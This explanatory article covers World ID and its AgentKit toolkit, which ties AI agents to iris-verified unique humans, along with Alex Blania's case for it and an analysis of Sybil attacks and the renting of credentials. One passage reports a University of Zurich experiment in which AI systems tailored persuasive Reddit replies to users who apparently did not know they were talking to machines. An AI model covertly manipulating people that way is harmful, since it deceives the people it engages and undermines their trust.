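# Alex Blania on World ID for AI agents acting for verified humans

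## Who Alex Blania is and what World ID proves

Alex Blania is the co-founder and chief executive of Tools for Humanity, the company that builds the technology behind World, an identity and payment network formerly called Worldcoin. He expects AI to produce almost all activity on the internet. He proposes that an AI agent should be able to prove that it acts for a unique, verified human. It would do this with World ID, a credential that people hold on their phones and get by having a device photograph their irises.

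The proposal addresses a practical problem. Suppose an AI agent asks a ticket shop's website for two seats. The shop can't tell from the request whether the agent is a customer's assistant or one of a thousand bots that a single tout runs, each asking for two seats.

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as booking or buying, rather than only answering questions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), describes a loop in which the agent plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The customer and the tout are both principals using software, so the shop gains little from learning that a program sent the request. It needs to know how many principals there are. The tout is carrying out a Sybil attack,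 in which one party poses as many separate users to get around per-user limits.

Website operators have long relied on substitutes for that knowledge. They counted each network address as one user, and where that failed they set a puzzle (a CAPTCHA) that people could solve and programs could not. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) describes how both methods failed. By 2010, services were reselling human labour to solve CAPTCHAs for as little as one dollar per thousand, and programs can now solve them too. Automated traffic made up more than 53% of web traffic in 2025. Porcelli also cites an older result by the computer scientist John Douceur, which showed that Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority to certify identities.

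Asking agents to identify themselves has not helped much either. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) reports that sites refuse an agent that identifies itself as AI about one time in five, based on a name that nobody can verify. Most of those refusals disappear when the agent claims to be an ordinary browser, so honest agents get less access than disguised ones.

### Blania, Altman and the token

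Blania grew up in Germany and was doing research for a master's degree at the California Institute of Technology when the entrepreneur Max Novendstern emailed him in 2019. Novendstern had been discussing a global cryptocurrency network with Sam Altman, and the two wanted technical people. According to TIME's *The Orb Will See You Now* (May 2025), Altman told Blania when they met that smarter-than-human AI was inevitable and that soon nobody could assume that anything they read, saw or heard online came from a human. Altman was also certain that cryptocurrency would matter a great deal and that a crypto network is worth little without scale. Blania joined as a co-founder.

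StationLM's *Alex Blania on Proof of Human and Building World's Identity Network* (2026) is a transcript of an interview Blania gave in April 2026 on the podcast of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in the project. He said the founders started from the assumption that AI systems would eventually pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart. They also assumed that AI systems would act on their own across the internet. Both assumptions were speculative in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. The first has since proved correct. Porcelli cites an experiment in which judges took a model with a humanlike persona for the human 73% of the time.

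Blania has a financial interest in the outcome. People who enrol receive World's own cryptocurrency, also called Worldcoin, and the founders' theory was that the token would gain value as more people joined. According to TIME, 75% of all Worldcoins are for users, and the backers and staff of Tools for Humanity, including Blania and Altman, share the remaining 25%. Fortune (2023), citing the project's white paper, divided that 25% into 13.5% for investors, 9.8% for the initial development team and 1.7% in reserve. These figures are for groups, so they don't show how much Blania himself holds. He told TIME, "I'm really excited to make a lot of money." The token still funds World's growth. In July, Dina (2026) reported in *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* that the foundation had sold locked Worldcoin to expand World ID, in a round led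 by Pantera Capital.

Altman co-founded Tools for Humanity and is also chief executive of OpenAI, as the journalist Jeff John Roberts noted in October in Andrew Nusca's Fortune newsletter, *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (2026). Tools for Humanity sells a way to tell whom AI agents act for, and OpenAI sells agents, including the coding agent Codex, one of the products that Reid and colleagues name.

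### From the Orb to a proof

Blania divides the system into two stages, verification and authentication, which he compares to getting a passport and showing it.

People verify themselves at an Orb, a sphere with a camera that TIME compared in size to a beach ball and Roberts to a football. The person installs an app, holds up a QR code and looks into the lens. The Orb first checks that a living person is present, using a neural network that combines readings from an infrared camera, a thermometer and other sensors. This is partly to stop anyone from passing with a picture of an eye on a screen. The Orb then photographs the irises through a telephoto lens and turns their pattern into an iris code, a binary number of 12,800 digits. Tools for Humanity says the Orb processes the data in temporary memory, deletes it afterwards and leaves an encrypted copy on the person's phone.

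The system next checks whether the same person has enrolled before. This requires comparing the new iris code with all the earlier ones, so some data has to leave the device. The system splits the code into pieces and sends each piece to a different computer, so that no computer ever holds the whole code. The computers then calculate the answer together, using a technique called multi-party computation. For example, suppose one computer holds 52 and another holds −45. The hidden number is their sum, 7, but neither piece alone is enough to calculate it. If each computer adds its share of a second hidden number to the number it holds, the two totals add up to the sum of the hidden numbers. Comparing iris codes takes more than addition, so the real computers must also exchange messages during the calculation. The result is a yes or no on whether the person is new.

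If the answer is yes, the phone keeps the secret that makes the World ID usable. By Blania's account, no server and nobody at the company has it. When a website asks for proof, the phone computes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is roughly "I hold a secret that belongs to someone in the set of verified people". According to WorldDAO's *worldcoin protocol*, a copy of an older white paper, the site's developer supplies an identifier for the app and for the action, such as "buy tickets for this concert", and the proof establishes uniqueness within that context. A second attempt by the same holder at the same action therefore shows up as a repeat, which is the most important protection against Sybil attacks. Attempts at different sites do not match, and Worldcoin promises in *Privacy*, an early page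 of its developer documentation, that nobody can link a user across applications or learn the iris code behind a proof.

The ticket shop would then count a tout with one World ID as one buyer, however many bots the tout runs. The shop would still not know who the tout is. The design described so far covers a person with a phone in hand. Passing the credential to software takes another step, and World released a developer toolkit for it, AgentKit, in March 2026.

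Blania concedes that authentication is less secure on old phones. The Orb also sends the phone a signed image of the person's face, which the phone later uses to check that the same person is still using the World ID. In the interview that StationLM transcribed, he said a recent iPhone can do this with reasonable security. On an old Android phone, an attacker can show the camera a deepfake or feed one directly into the video stream, and owners of such phones might have to return to an Orb a couple of times a year. World ID is therefore stronger evidence that a person enrolled only once than that the same person is using the phone now.

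### Why the iris

Blania and his colleagues considered other ways to establish that an account belongs to one human. One was a web of trust, in which people vouch for each other and point to years of ordinary activity online. They dropped it because an AI could also build up such a history and vouch for five more AIs. Another was government identity documents. Blania objects that a state should not control infrastructure that free speech depends on, that anonymity is hard to preserve, and that excellent documents in one country do not help a platform with three billion users around the world.

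The second of these rejections looks weaker than the first. EU law now requires every member state to offer its residents a digital identity wallet containing data unique to each person within that state. Porcelli's design would turn that data into anonymous tokens without a new biometric scan, though a working version still depends on wallets and a registered issuer. Blania's point about coverage still holds, because most internet users live outside the EU.

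That left biometrics. Blania contrasts the check World ID needs with Face ID, the system that unlocks an iPhone. Face ID makes a one-to-one comparison between a new picture of a face and the one stored on that phone. To prove that a person is unique, a system must compare them with everyone enrolled to establish that they haven't already signed up.

Checking a newcomer against everyone already enrolled requires a far lower error rate than unlocking a phone. Let *f* be the chance that a single comparison mistakes one stranger for another, and *n* the number of people enrolled. A newcomer faces *n* comparisons, so the expected number of false matches is *n* × *f*, and the chance of at least one, treating the comparisons as independent, is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. An error rate of one in a million is excellent for a phone, but with 18 million people enrolled it would produce an average of 18 false matches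 per newcomer, and the system would turn away practically every honest applicant. To limit wrongful rejections to about one newcomer in a hundred, *f* would have to be near one in 1.8 billion. Loosening the rules for accepting newcomers would not make up for a weak biometric, because more people could then enrol twice.

Blania called this an exponential problem, which overstates the growth. The number of comparisons for each new user grows in proportion to the number of users, *n*, and the total number of pairs grows with *n*². His conclusion, which doesn't depend on exponential growth, is that faces and fingerprints can't reliably tell people apart beyond tens of millions of users, but the iris carries enough information to do so.

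This choice requires special hardware. Identity checks normally use sensors that phones already have, as the research firm Forrester points out in *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*, and customers have usually been unwilling to pay for extra ones. The Orb cost about $50 million to design, according to TIME.

World also accepts weaker evidence than an Orb scan. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services*, from April 2026, lists a selfie and a government document as alternatives to the Orb. Each company that uses World ID chooses the level it requires. Blania estimates that the selfie check might limit one person to 10 or 20 accounts instead of a hundred, and he expects deepfakes to break it eventually. The "Proof of Human" label still requires an Orb, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads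 in More Than 150 Countries* (2026). Anyone who relies on a World ID needs to know which check was used.

### What a World ID leaves open

The basic World ID proof does not give a person's name or confirm their identity. Some services add an identity check. On Zoom, for example, a badge indicates that the person on the call is human and is who they claim to be.

World ID also doesn't prove that someone has good intentions. A fraudster can have their irises scanned and enrol like anyone else. The credential can limit the fraudster to one account where a site's rules allow only one, and make it harder to return under a new identity after a ban, but only if holders keep their credentials to themselves. Porcelli recalls that users of Idena, an earlier project that verified people through tests they all took at the same time, rented out their keys.

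A World ID also does not show who or what wrote a text, so it cannot separate human writing from AI writing. A verified person can paste in a chatbot's answer, and the proof will be just as valid. Porcelli admits the same about *Clear Human Web*, where a person may vouch for a page that a machine wrote.

For years World called what it certifies "proof of personhood", but it now calls it "proof of human". Researchers still use "personhood credential" for any credential that proves its holder is a real, unique person without revealing who. Blania explained the change in April 2026. The team had begun to think that AIs would at some point have personhood too, and people he knew at OpenAI warned him, in what he described as a half-joking exchange, that the public would hate him for denying AIs that status. "Human" avoids that argument and is closer to what the Orb tests, since an iris is evidence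 of a human body and is irrelevant to whether an AI could count as a person.

### How many people have one

World ID has verified far fewer people than planned. Tools for Humanity had verified 12 million by May 2025, when it was aiming for 50 million by the end of that year. In July 2025, on the Bankless podcast episode *Can Worldcoin Fix The Internet's 99% Bot Problem?* (2025), Blania said the app had 30 million accounts and 14 million verified people. By April 2026 he was citing 40 million accounts and 18 million verified people, while the company gave Axios a verified total of 17.9 million. World's listing in Apple's App Store has since said more than 18 million, and Porcelli, in a revision dated 31 October 2026, still gives about 18 million. Unless that last figure was already old, growth has nearly stopped. All of these totals come from the company.

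Axios, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that about 1.1 million of the holders, roughly 6%, were in North America. Blania attributes the low share to the previous US administration's stance on cryptocurrency, which led the company to hold back from the American market until 2025. In July of that year it had about 200 Orbs in the country. He estimates it needs around 50,000 to put one within 15 minutes of the average American, and in April 2026 he said 90% of the company's effort over the following year would go into the United States.

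## Blania's argument for tying agents to verified humans

Blania has made his case in pieces, mostly in podcast interviews. In its strongest form it runs:

1. AI systems will soon generate nearly all activity on the internet.
2. Much of that activity will be useful, because it will come from agents doing what people asked them to do. A service that shut out all software would shut out its own customers.
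3. Services won't be able to remove the harmful part by detecting bots and blocking them, because AI systems will behave online as people do.
4. The harm comes mainly from one person multiplying into thousands of accounts.
5. Services therefore need to know whether a unique human stands behind an agent, so that they can limit what each human gets.

The conclusion does not mention World ID. Any credential that proves uniqueness would satisfy it, so Blania also has to show that the alternatives to the Orb fail.

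### Forecasts and measurements

In May 2025 Blania told the technology talk show TBPN (2025) that the internet had seen about 1% of what the next 24 months would bring. He expected AI to create more than 90% of online activity and content at some point after a capable open-source agent appeared. On Bankless in July 2025, he put the figure at "way north of 99%" of everything happening on the internet. In Sourcery's *Inside Sam Altman's "Proof of Human" Co. 'Tools for Humanity'* in February 2026, he put it at 99.9% of all internet traffic, "or something". In April 2026 he said that bot activity was less than 1% of what it would be in a year or two.

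Measured shares are much lower. Cloudflare, whose network handles requests for a large part of the web, found in June 2026 that bots sent 57.6% of HTTP requests. An HTTP request is the message a browser or program sends to ask a server for a page, picture or other data. Opening a news page can trigger a hundred requests, while a program checking a price may need only one. A search engine's crawler may request a million pages that no person reads.

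The share of requests that come from bots therefore does not measure their share of users, accounts, posts or attention. *When AI Bots Look Human* (Siquiera, 2026) makes this point about the 2025 figure of just over 53%, which includes crawlers, scanners and scripts and does not mean that half the people one meets online are bots. The figure also does not separate AI agents from the simple scripts that have run on the web for decades. It counts bots that pass for ordinary browsers as people, which makes the bot share look smaller than it is.

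The forecasts imply far more bot traffic than has been measured. At the measured share of 57.6%, bots send 1.36 requests for every human one. If human traffic stayed constant and bot traffic grew a hundredfold, the ratio would be 136 to one and the bots' share 99.3%. Blania's "less than 1%" and "north of 99%" are thus roughly the same forecast. For bots to reach 99.9%, their traffic would have to grow about 735-fold.

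A hundredfold rise in two years means a tenfold rise each year. The ratio of bot to human requests rose by only about a fifth between the 2025 figure and Cloudflare's, though this comparison is rough because the two figures may define bots differently. AI agent traffic could also be growing much faster than bot traffic as a whole. If agents sent 1% of requests today and their traffic grew tenfold a year while all other traffic stayed constant, they would send about half of all requests after two years. The measurements so far neither refute Blania's claim nor support the 99% figure.

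Blania's argument depends less on these numbers than his emphasis suggests. A ticket shop has to limit touts whether bots send 58% of its requests or 99.9%. The forecasts mainly affect how soon services must act and how much they would lose by turning all software away.

Blania's dated predictions have a mixed record so far. In July 2025 he expected a very competent open-source agent later that year or early in the next. He was right. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, collected more than 200,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within months of its launch, and OpenAI hired its creator, Peter Steinberger. Blania also bet that month that World ID would work with many of the services his hosts cared about within 12 to 24 months, or by July 2027 at the latest. Singal (2026) reported in October, in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, that World has since launched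 tools for banks that include AI agent verification, although a launch does not show how many banks will use them.

In his boldest prediction, Blania told Sourcery that platforms like X would become unusable within months, or two years at most, unless they found completely new technical solutions. The two years end in February 2028, so the prediction is still open. Even then it will be hard to judge, because Blania gave no measure of "usable" and any new safeguard X adopts could explain why it stayed usable.

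### Why he gives up on catching bots

Blania calls fighting bots a lost cause. He says X probably blocks millions of automated accounts a day and still can't keep up. He expects future ones to be harder to spot, since an AI account can post for months, answer people sensibly and earn a reputation before its owner uses it for anything harmful. He often cites an experiment in which University of Zurich researchers had AI systems reply to people on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The systems tailored their arguments to each person's earlier posts. Blania says they were very good at changing opinions, and a TBPN host remarked that the users didn't seem to know what was happening.

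Detection can still help. Cloudflare's 57.6% consists of bots that were detected, and a filter that misses some bots still raises the cost of running the rest. Blania relies on detection himself. The Orb has to catch fake eyes, and he told Bankless that the company looks for Orbs that behave oddly, such as by enrolling far more people than usual. He also accepts that a sufficiently advanced AI might fool an Orb by emitting light at the right wavelengths, and he expects AI to help build the countermeasure.

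Blania therefore proposes moving detection from every website to one purpose-built device, the Orb. This is a reasonable tradeoff, because an attacker can test a website's defences millions of times from a desk but has to be physically present to test an Orb's.

### One person, many accounts

The fourth premise explains why Blania is relaxed about AI-written text. On TBPN in February 2026, he said AI would help edit basically everything he writes, and that this was fine as long as he could not create 500,000 accounts to post it.

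Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that became popular early in 2026, shows how easily one person can run many agents. Fortune (2026) reported that the site listed more than 1.6 million agents, while researchers at the security firm Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners in its database, an average of 94 agents per owner. Gal Nagli of Wiz added that nobody could verify whether a post came from an agent or from a person posing as one. Running many agents is not necessarily abuse on a site built for them, but a visitor who assumed that each agent represented a different person would have greatly overestimated how many people were interested. Blania said at the time that Sybil attacks had inflated Moltbook's apparent usage. By April he was saying that Moltbook and OpenClaw, then called Clawdbot, had led many platforms to contact his company.

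Some of the harm he describes does not depend on multiplication, however. He warns of callers who use AI to imitate a grandson's voice and trick elderly people, which takes only one call. The Zurich experiment also fits his premise poorly, because a persuasive AI could do much the same through a single verified account. When TBPN's hosts asked about a data breach at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, where criminals had bribed customer support staff, Blania said his system would probably not help against that kind of attack. His premise fits ticket touting, spam and fake engagement much better than fraud against a chosen victim.

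Platforms may also want the information less than the conclusion assumes. A TBPN host asked why a social network should stop a bot that draws a real person back to the site, where the network can show them ads. Blania conceded the point up to a limit. Beyond it, he said, users will tire of arguing with machines and leave, and the network will lose its advertising business. His prediction is plausible, but a network that earns money from bot-driven engagement has a reason to wait and see whether it comes true.

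Blania expects some verified people to rent out their identities, but he argues that hiring people one by one yields far fewer accounts than software does. He is therefore defending a rate limit, which can be useful even if some people get around it.

### A human, an agent for a human, or just an agent

Blania gave his clearest account of delegation in the April 2026 interview that StationLM transcribed. The investor Andreessen Horowitz hosted the interview, and its co-founder Ben Horowitz took part and mostly agreed with Blania. The hosts of TBPN asked him harder questions.

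In April Blania divided what people meet online into three categories: a human, an agent acting on behalf of a human, and just an agent. A conventional bot check distinguishes only humans from machines, so it treats a customer's shopping assistant and a spammer's script alike. The second category is his reason for extending World ID to software.

Blania expects everyone to have agents, perhaps several each, with different tasks and even different characters. Users would approve specific actions or give an agent certain rights. If a user gave an agent the right to buy groceries, for example, they would find out what it bought afterwards instead of approving each purchase first. Blania did not say which approach should be the norm, or how broad a right could be.

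Blania said that platforms such as X and Instagram could decide whether to let an agent post on its owner's account. Proof that an agent acts for a human would therefore not entitle it to access. A ticket shop might admit such agents and count their purchases against their owner's limit, while a dating app might refuse them because its users came to meet people. Leaving the choice to services makes the proposal easier to accept, since none has to change its rules. It also means that someone who delegates a World ID to an agent can't know in advance where it will be useful.

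In an earlier version of the argument, he told TBPN in May 2025 that people would need to know that an agent acts on behalf of "one human". The important property, he said, was that nobody could deploy thousands or tens of thousands of AIs. He did not say that each person should have only one agent. He wanted to count people, which fits his later remark about several agents each. If a shop allowed two seats per agent, a buyer with five agents would get ten seats, so the limit has to apply to the person.

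That month Blania also discussed delegated rights with Ali Yahya of Andreessen Horowitz's crypto arm. According to Solana Compass' summary of their talk, *Ship or Die at Accelerate 2025* (2025), the agents they discussed would manage wallets and credentials under rules set by their users. By April 2026 Blania had combined the two ideas, with the agent linked to a unique human and given limited permissions.

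The three categories don't make clear how to classify agents that work for companies, as many will. A retailer's purchasing agent, for example, acts for an organisation, which can't be verified by an iris scan. Blania's scheme could class it as just an agent, although it has a legitimate principal, or tie it to an employee, who would then use up their personal limit on the employer's business.

### The alternatives he rejects

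Blania objects to webs of trust because AIs can build up histories and vouch for each other. This objection is strong against any system in which anybody can vouch. It is weaker where only people who have proved their uniqueness can vouch, because an attacker then needs a real person for each dishonest voucher. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) combines two types of credential to show that someone is real, unique and reputable, with a trusted authority attesting to uniqueness. Vouching can thus add to a uniqueness check, but Blania is right that somebody still has to carry out that check.

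Apart from global coverage, Blania's main worry about government IDs is tracking. He told TBPN that a government would find it really hard to build an untraceable system, and that some countries might require official ID on almost every part of the internet. In a July 2025 Bankless interview, he said that even passports with chips, combined with zero-knowledge proofs, would offer much less privacy than World ID, though he also called them the most promising alternative. World accepts these passports. Its system uses the signature on the chip to spot duplicates and, by his account, keeps the holder anonymous. He said in April that platforms could choose this option but that practically none had, which he attributed to stigma.

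The best technical reply is that a credential's anonymity depends more on its design than on who issues it. Personhood credentials are anonymous by definition, a property Tobin South pointed to in a 2024 MIT News interview about a white paper by researchers from MIT, OpenAI, Microsoft and elsewhere. Tech Policy Press gives the example of a signed credential that proves to a website that its holder is over 21 without showing the ID itself. Hiding a name is not enough to prevent tracking, because if someone shows every site the same identifier, the sites can link those visits. A government could avoid that with the kind of proofs World uses, but Blania doubts whether governments would choose to.

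Biometric Update's *Are we human or are we agents* describes a March 2026 white paper in which World maintains that neither government digital ID nor Face ID can supply proper proof of human. It also reports a political objection from Phil Windley, who runs a digital identity foundation and takes the opposite view. Windley argues that private companies can't provide the public basis such a system needs, and he wants a digital identity that the state endorses and the individual holds. He asks who governs the system, who may revoke a credential, what rights people have and what happens when it fails. Blania objects to states as gatekeepers, but a company that built the only large network of Orbs would also be one, so these questions apply to Tools for Humanity as much as to any government.

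Users' preferences for who issues a credential seem to depend on the service. Sharma (2025), in *Verifying Humanness*, reports that participants preferred governments or local authorities as issuers for government services, and private companies with oversight for social media. One participant explicitly did not want a government-issued credential for social media, which supports Blania. Ide and Sharma (2025), in *Personhood Credentials*, drew on user interviews to recommend a choice of verification methods and decentralised issuance. That recommendation fits poorly with making one company's device the only way to get the strongest credential.

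Blania predicted in April that social platforms would try face checks on phones within a couple of months and that these would break. His objection to faces as proof of uniqueness among billions of people is sound, but he also estimates that World's selfie check would limit each person to 10 or 20 accounts. For someone who could otherwise open 500,000, that cuts the number by a factor of at least 25,000, and going from 20 accounts to one cuts it only by a further factor of 20. A social network trying to stop mass manipulation might therefore accept the selfie check, while a ticket shop or a benefits office would not.

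That reply works only until deepfakes can pass the selfie check, and in February 2026 Blania expected real-time deepfakes within twelve months. Deepfakes are his strongest argument for special hardware, though that hardware need not scan irises. He told Bankless that palm veins could work too, and that competitors were raising money to build palm-based and face-based devices.

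## How a World ID is delegated to an agent, and what has been done with it

Tools for Humanity planned for delegation before any of its products offered it. In 2025 its chief product officer, Tiago Sada, told TIME that the company had built everything to be "very easily delegatable to an agent". TIME pointed out a commercial reason for this, which was that the agents OpenAI and others were developing would be less useful if most services required a World ID from a person. Delegation solves much of that problem by letting an agent use a person's World ID.

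Sada has since compared delegation to a power of attorney, a document that authorises one person to act for another. He has explained the feature in public more than Blania has, partly because he replaced Blania at an April 2026 launch event. Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV, AI agent management role with selfie biometrics* reports that Blania was due to host the event with Altman but was in hospital.

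A power of attorney names the person who grants it and usually lists what the agent may do, and the grantor can normally withdraw it. AgentKit deliberately leaves out the person's name. It is less clear whether AgentKit specifies what the agent may do or lets the person withdraw the delegation.

### Linking the agent to a person

An agent that uses AgentKit needs a crypto wallet, which for this purpose is a private key and a public address. The agent signs messages with the key, and anyone who knows the address can check that the signature is genuine.

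In *I Bought a $100 Hat for $0*, bykamo, a developer in Kyoto, describes delegating a World ID to an agent. The developer generated a key on a home computer and ran a registration command, which displayed a QR code. When the developer scanned the code with World's app, the phone produced a zero-knowledge proof that a verified person was making the request. AgentBook, a program on World's own blockchain, then recorded the agent's address with an anonymous identifier for the developer. World paid the transaction fee.

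The agent therefore never holds the World ID, only a public record that a unique human backs its address. *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents* (Snow, 2026) reported at the launch that one person can register many agents. All of them lead back to the same identifier.

### One request from start to finish

Exa, a search service that agents can use, accepts AgentKit. Exa's *What is AgentKit?* sets out the exchange:

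1. The agent requests a search without giving an account key.
2. Exa's server replies with the web's standard code 402, "Payment Required". The payment protocol x402, which Coinbase and Cloudflare started, takes its name from this code. The reply contains a price in USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, and a challenge for the agent to sign.
3. The agent signs the challenge with its private key and sends the request again.
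4. The server checks the signature, looks up the agent's address in AgentBook and finds the identifier of the human behind it.
5. If that human has free requests left, the server returns the search results. If not, the agent has to pay.

The challenge includes the site's domain, the time and a value meant for one use, so that a thief who copies the signature can't use it elsewhere. It expires after five minutes by default, according to Worldcoin's *agentkit-x402*, a set of instructions for agents.

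Exa gives each human 100 free search requests and 100 free requests for page contents per calendar month. Unregistered agents can also use Exa, but they must pay from the first request.

Services can set other terms. Worldcoin lists three: free access for every human-backed agent, a free trial with a limit per human, and a discount, for which the agent sends a proof and a reduced payment. The instructions tell agents to look for an AgentKit offer before paying anything.

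Browserbase, which runs web browsers for agents, charges every agent that comes through x402. According to Browserbase's *AgentKit by Tools for Humanity*, an agent that only pays gets a standard browser, while one that also has a proof gets a "Verified" browser, which the company's bot-protection partners recognise. This could help keep websites from blocking honest agents.

It does not help those websites count people, however. Browserbase checks the proof only when a session starts, and the sites an agent then visits receive neither its wallet address nor a World ID. A ticket shop would know that a browser was Verified, but not whether the last hundred such browsers all belonged to one tout. To enforce a limit per human, the shop would have to check AgentBook itself or have someone else do it.

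### What services can see, and how the link ends

A service that looks up an agent in AgentBook gets a lasting identifier but no name. AgentBook has one entry for each agent, and every service consults it, so two services that compared their logs could see that they had dealt with the same human. A person who uses World ID directly has more privacy, because each site gets a different proof.

In bykamo's account, the discount code that the developer's agent received ended in the same eight characters as the identifier from registration. This supports the same reading, because it suggests that the discount server used the AgentBook entry. Somebody with one agent for shopping and another for job applications might not want a record connecting the two, but using a separate wallet for each would not prevent this, because all of a person's wallets share one identifier. Since AgentBook is on a blockchain,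 outsiders may also be able to find every address linked to that identifier.

With a shared identifier, the person uses the phone once, and the agent can then work alone on any number of sites. A separate proof for each new site would protect privacy better but would probably require the phone each time, or a more complicated design.

Withdrawing the authority is harder than granting it. Worldcoin's instructions give a one-time command for registering a wallet but none for removing it. Browserbase notes that ending a browser session does not unregister the wallet. A user who stops trusting an agent can delete its private key, but this works only if there are no other copies. If someone has stolen the key, deleting it would not stop the thief from using up the person's free allowances, or from behaving badly enough for services to block the person's identifier.

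The entry that bykamo describes also has no list of permitted tasks, spending limit or end date. Users who want limits like those Blania described, such as permission to buy groceries, have to set them elsewhere, for instance by keeping little money in the wallet. So far AgentKit mainly confirms that an agent acts for someone, rather than defining what it is authorized to do.

### Why count humans and not wallets

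Suppose a service offers five free requests, and one person runs 1,000 agents, each with its own wallet. That person gets 5,000 free requests if the service counts wallets, but only five if it counts humans, because all the agents share one allowance. Getting 5,000 would then require 999 other verified people.

A small fee per request also discourages abuse, but it works less well when each request is worth more to the abuser. A one-cent fee would stop someone from sending a million spam messages to earn a few dollars, but it wouldn't stop a tout who expects to make $150 on a concert seat. A limit per human restricts the tout too, however much money they have.

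Each service counts uses itself, so the limit applies separately at each one. AgentLair (2026), a small email service for agents, gives each human three free emails and then charges one cent per message. Somebody who had used up those three emails could still make all their free searches at Exa.

### Hired people and rented credentials

Blania concedes that someone could hire a room full of verified people, but says the number of real humans still limits the scale of the abuse. Whether that limit is strict enough depends on how much each person's share is worth.

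Let *v* be the profit from using one person's allowance and *r* the price of renting that person's credential. Renting is profitable when *v* is greater than *r*, and *n* rented credentials earn *n* × (*v* − *r*) after rent. The table uses a rental price of $20, and all its figures are illustrative.

| What one human may have | Profit per human (*v*) | After $20 rent | With 100 rented credentials |
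|---|---|---|---|
| Five free requests worth one cent each | $0.05 | −$19.95 | −$1,995 |
| One free hat that resells for $60 | $60 | $40 | $4,000 |
| Two concert seats with a profit of $150 each | $300 | $280 | $28,000 |

On the same assumptions, a tout who wanted 5,000 seats would need 2,500 people. Renting their credentials would cost $50,000, and the seats would bring in $750,000. The supply of people would hardly be an obstacle, since 2,500 is about 0.014% of the 18 million who have a World ID. In Blania's other example, a person opens 500,000 accounts to post the same material. At one account per human, the rent would be $10 million, which would put off nearly everyone.

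His answer therefore works well against spam and fake engagement, where each account is worth very little. It works much less well for concert tickets, though they are one of the most natural uses for a per-person limit. A shop could allow one seat per person or tie tickets to names, but if it checks names at the door, it has less need for World ID.

Delegation probably makes it easier to rent a World ID. Without it, a renter needs the holder's phone, or needs the holder to be available whenever a site requires proof, and the phone may check the holder's face. With AgentKit, the holder registers the renter's wallet by scanning one QR code, which the renter could presumably send to a holder in another country. The face check offers little protection against a willing holder, who only has to cooperate once. If the registration stays in place, a single payment could buy an allowance that renews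 every month.

The shared count makes a rented credential less reliable. A holder could register wallets for ten different touts, but all ten would be competing for the same two seats. Because a tout can't easily tell how many others have paid, the price should fall and large operations should be harder to run. Services can also block an identifier after abuse, so the holder loses future access, but this will do little to deter holders who never intended to use those services.

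Evidence about what people would charge is indirect. In 2025 TIME's reporter received about $42 worth of Worldcoin for enrolling, and visitors to an Orb near Seoul got about $54. One student who enrolled in the city accepted the privacy terms unread and told the reporter, "I just came for the money." A 75-year-old woman refused because the reward was too small for giving up part of her identity. Snow adds that World's early growth relied heavily on offering tokens to people in the Global South, where a smaller payment might be enough. Scanning a QR code at home is also less trouble than visiting an Orb.

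The closest precedent is Idena, the earlier project whose users rented out their keys. None of this shows that a market in delegated World IDs exists today, but there has been little reason for one to develop while the credential mostly gets an agent free searches and a few emails. A better test will come when a service uses AgentKit to ration something people can resell at a large profit.

### From the beta to the hat sale

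World released AgentKit as a beta on 17 March 2026. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* describes it as a developer toolkit built to work with x402. At Exa and Browserbase, agents with proof of human backing get something extra, but agents without it can still buy the basic service. This makes AgentKit easy for a business to try, since no customers are turned away. It also means these services don't depend on AgentKit to keep abusers out.

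A prize-winning project from a New York programming competition used it more strictly. ETHGlobal's *Proof-of-Human* (2026) describes a system for selling scarce goods, such as limited-edition trainers, in which each verified human gets one place in a raffle, whether they enter in person or through an agent. The random draw removes the advantage that a fast program has in a first-come sale. The project is only a demonstration, since it handled payments on a test network.

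On 24 June World opened AgentKit to a wider group of users. According to Unchained, anyone with a verified World ID could connect it to one of several common agents, including Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw. They did this through an interface called ToolRouter, which also issued the key that linked the agent.

World demonstrated the system by offering 500 hats with the words "Human in the Loop", one per verified human. Agents found the shop through Exa, navigated its Shopify pages, applied a discount and completed the order. People in the United States, Germany, Japan and Britain claimed all 500, and Unchained reports that creating extra agents did not entitle anyone to extra hats.

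The hat in this "sale" was free, at least for bykamo, with a 100% discount on the $100 list price and free delivery to Kyoto. World's own server checked the agent's registration and issued the discount code. The developer suspects that the server calculates the code from the human's identifier. If so, a second request from the same human would produce the same code.

The sale shows that the whole process, from the phone scan to the delivery, can work outside a laboratory. It also shows that a shop on an ordinary retail platform can apply a per-human limit to purchases by agents. bykamo needed only a discount code and a normal shopping cart link, without special access to Shopify.

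The hat giveaway is poor evidence of demand, because people will take a free hat for many reasons, including curiosity about the technology. It is also a weak test of security, because a few hundred hats were hardly worth the trouble of renting credentials, and nobody has published a comparison with a similar giveaway that lacked the limit. The 500 orders show that 500 credentials were used, but they don't show that 500 people each wanted a hat, since a verified person could presumably have passed the discount code to somebody else.

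### The package for banks

Blania announced the next step, World ID for banking and finance, at the Money20/20 conference in Las Vegas. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman's World Debuts ID Verification for AI Agents* (2026) dates the announcement to 18 October and quotes World calling it its "first industry-specific push".

FinWave Japan's *World、金融機関向けAIセキュリティ「World ID for banking and finance」を発表* (2026) lists the World ID app, World ID for Zoom and AgentKit as the components of World ID for banking and finance. Most of the package already existed, and World ID for Zoom became generally available when the package was announced. Sandro Herbig, president of Tools for Humanity, described the package as a set of tools that add a layer of trust to a financial institution's internal and external systems.

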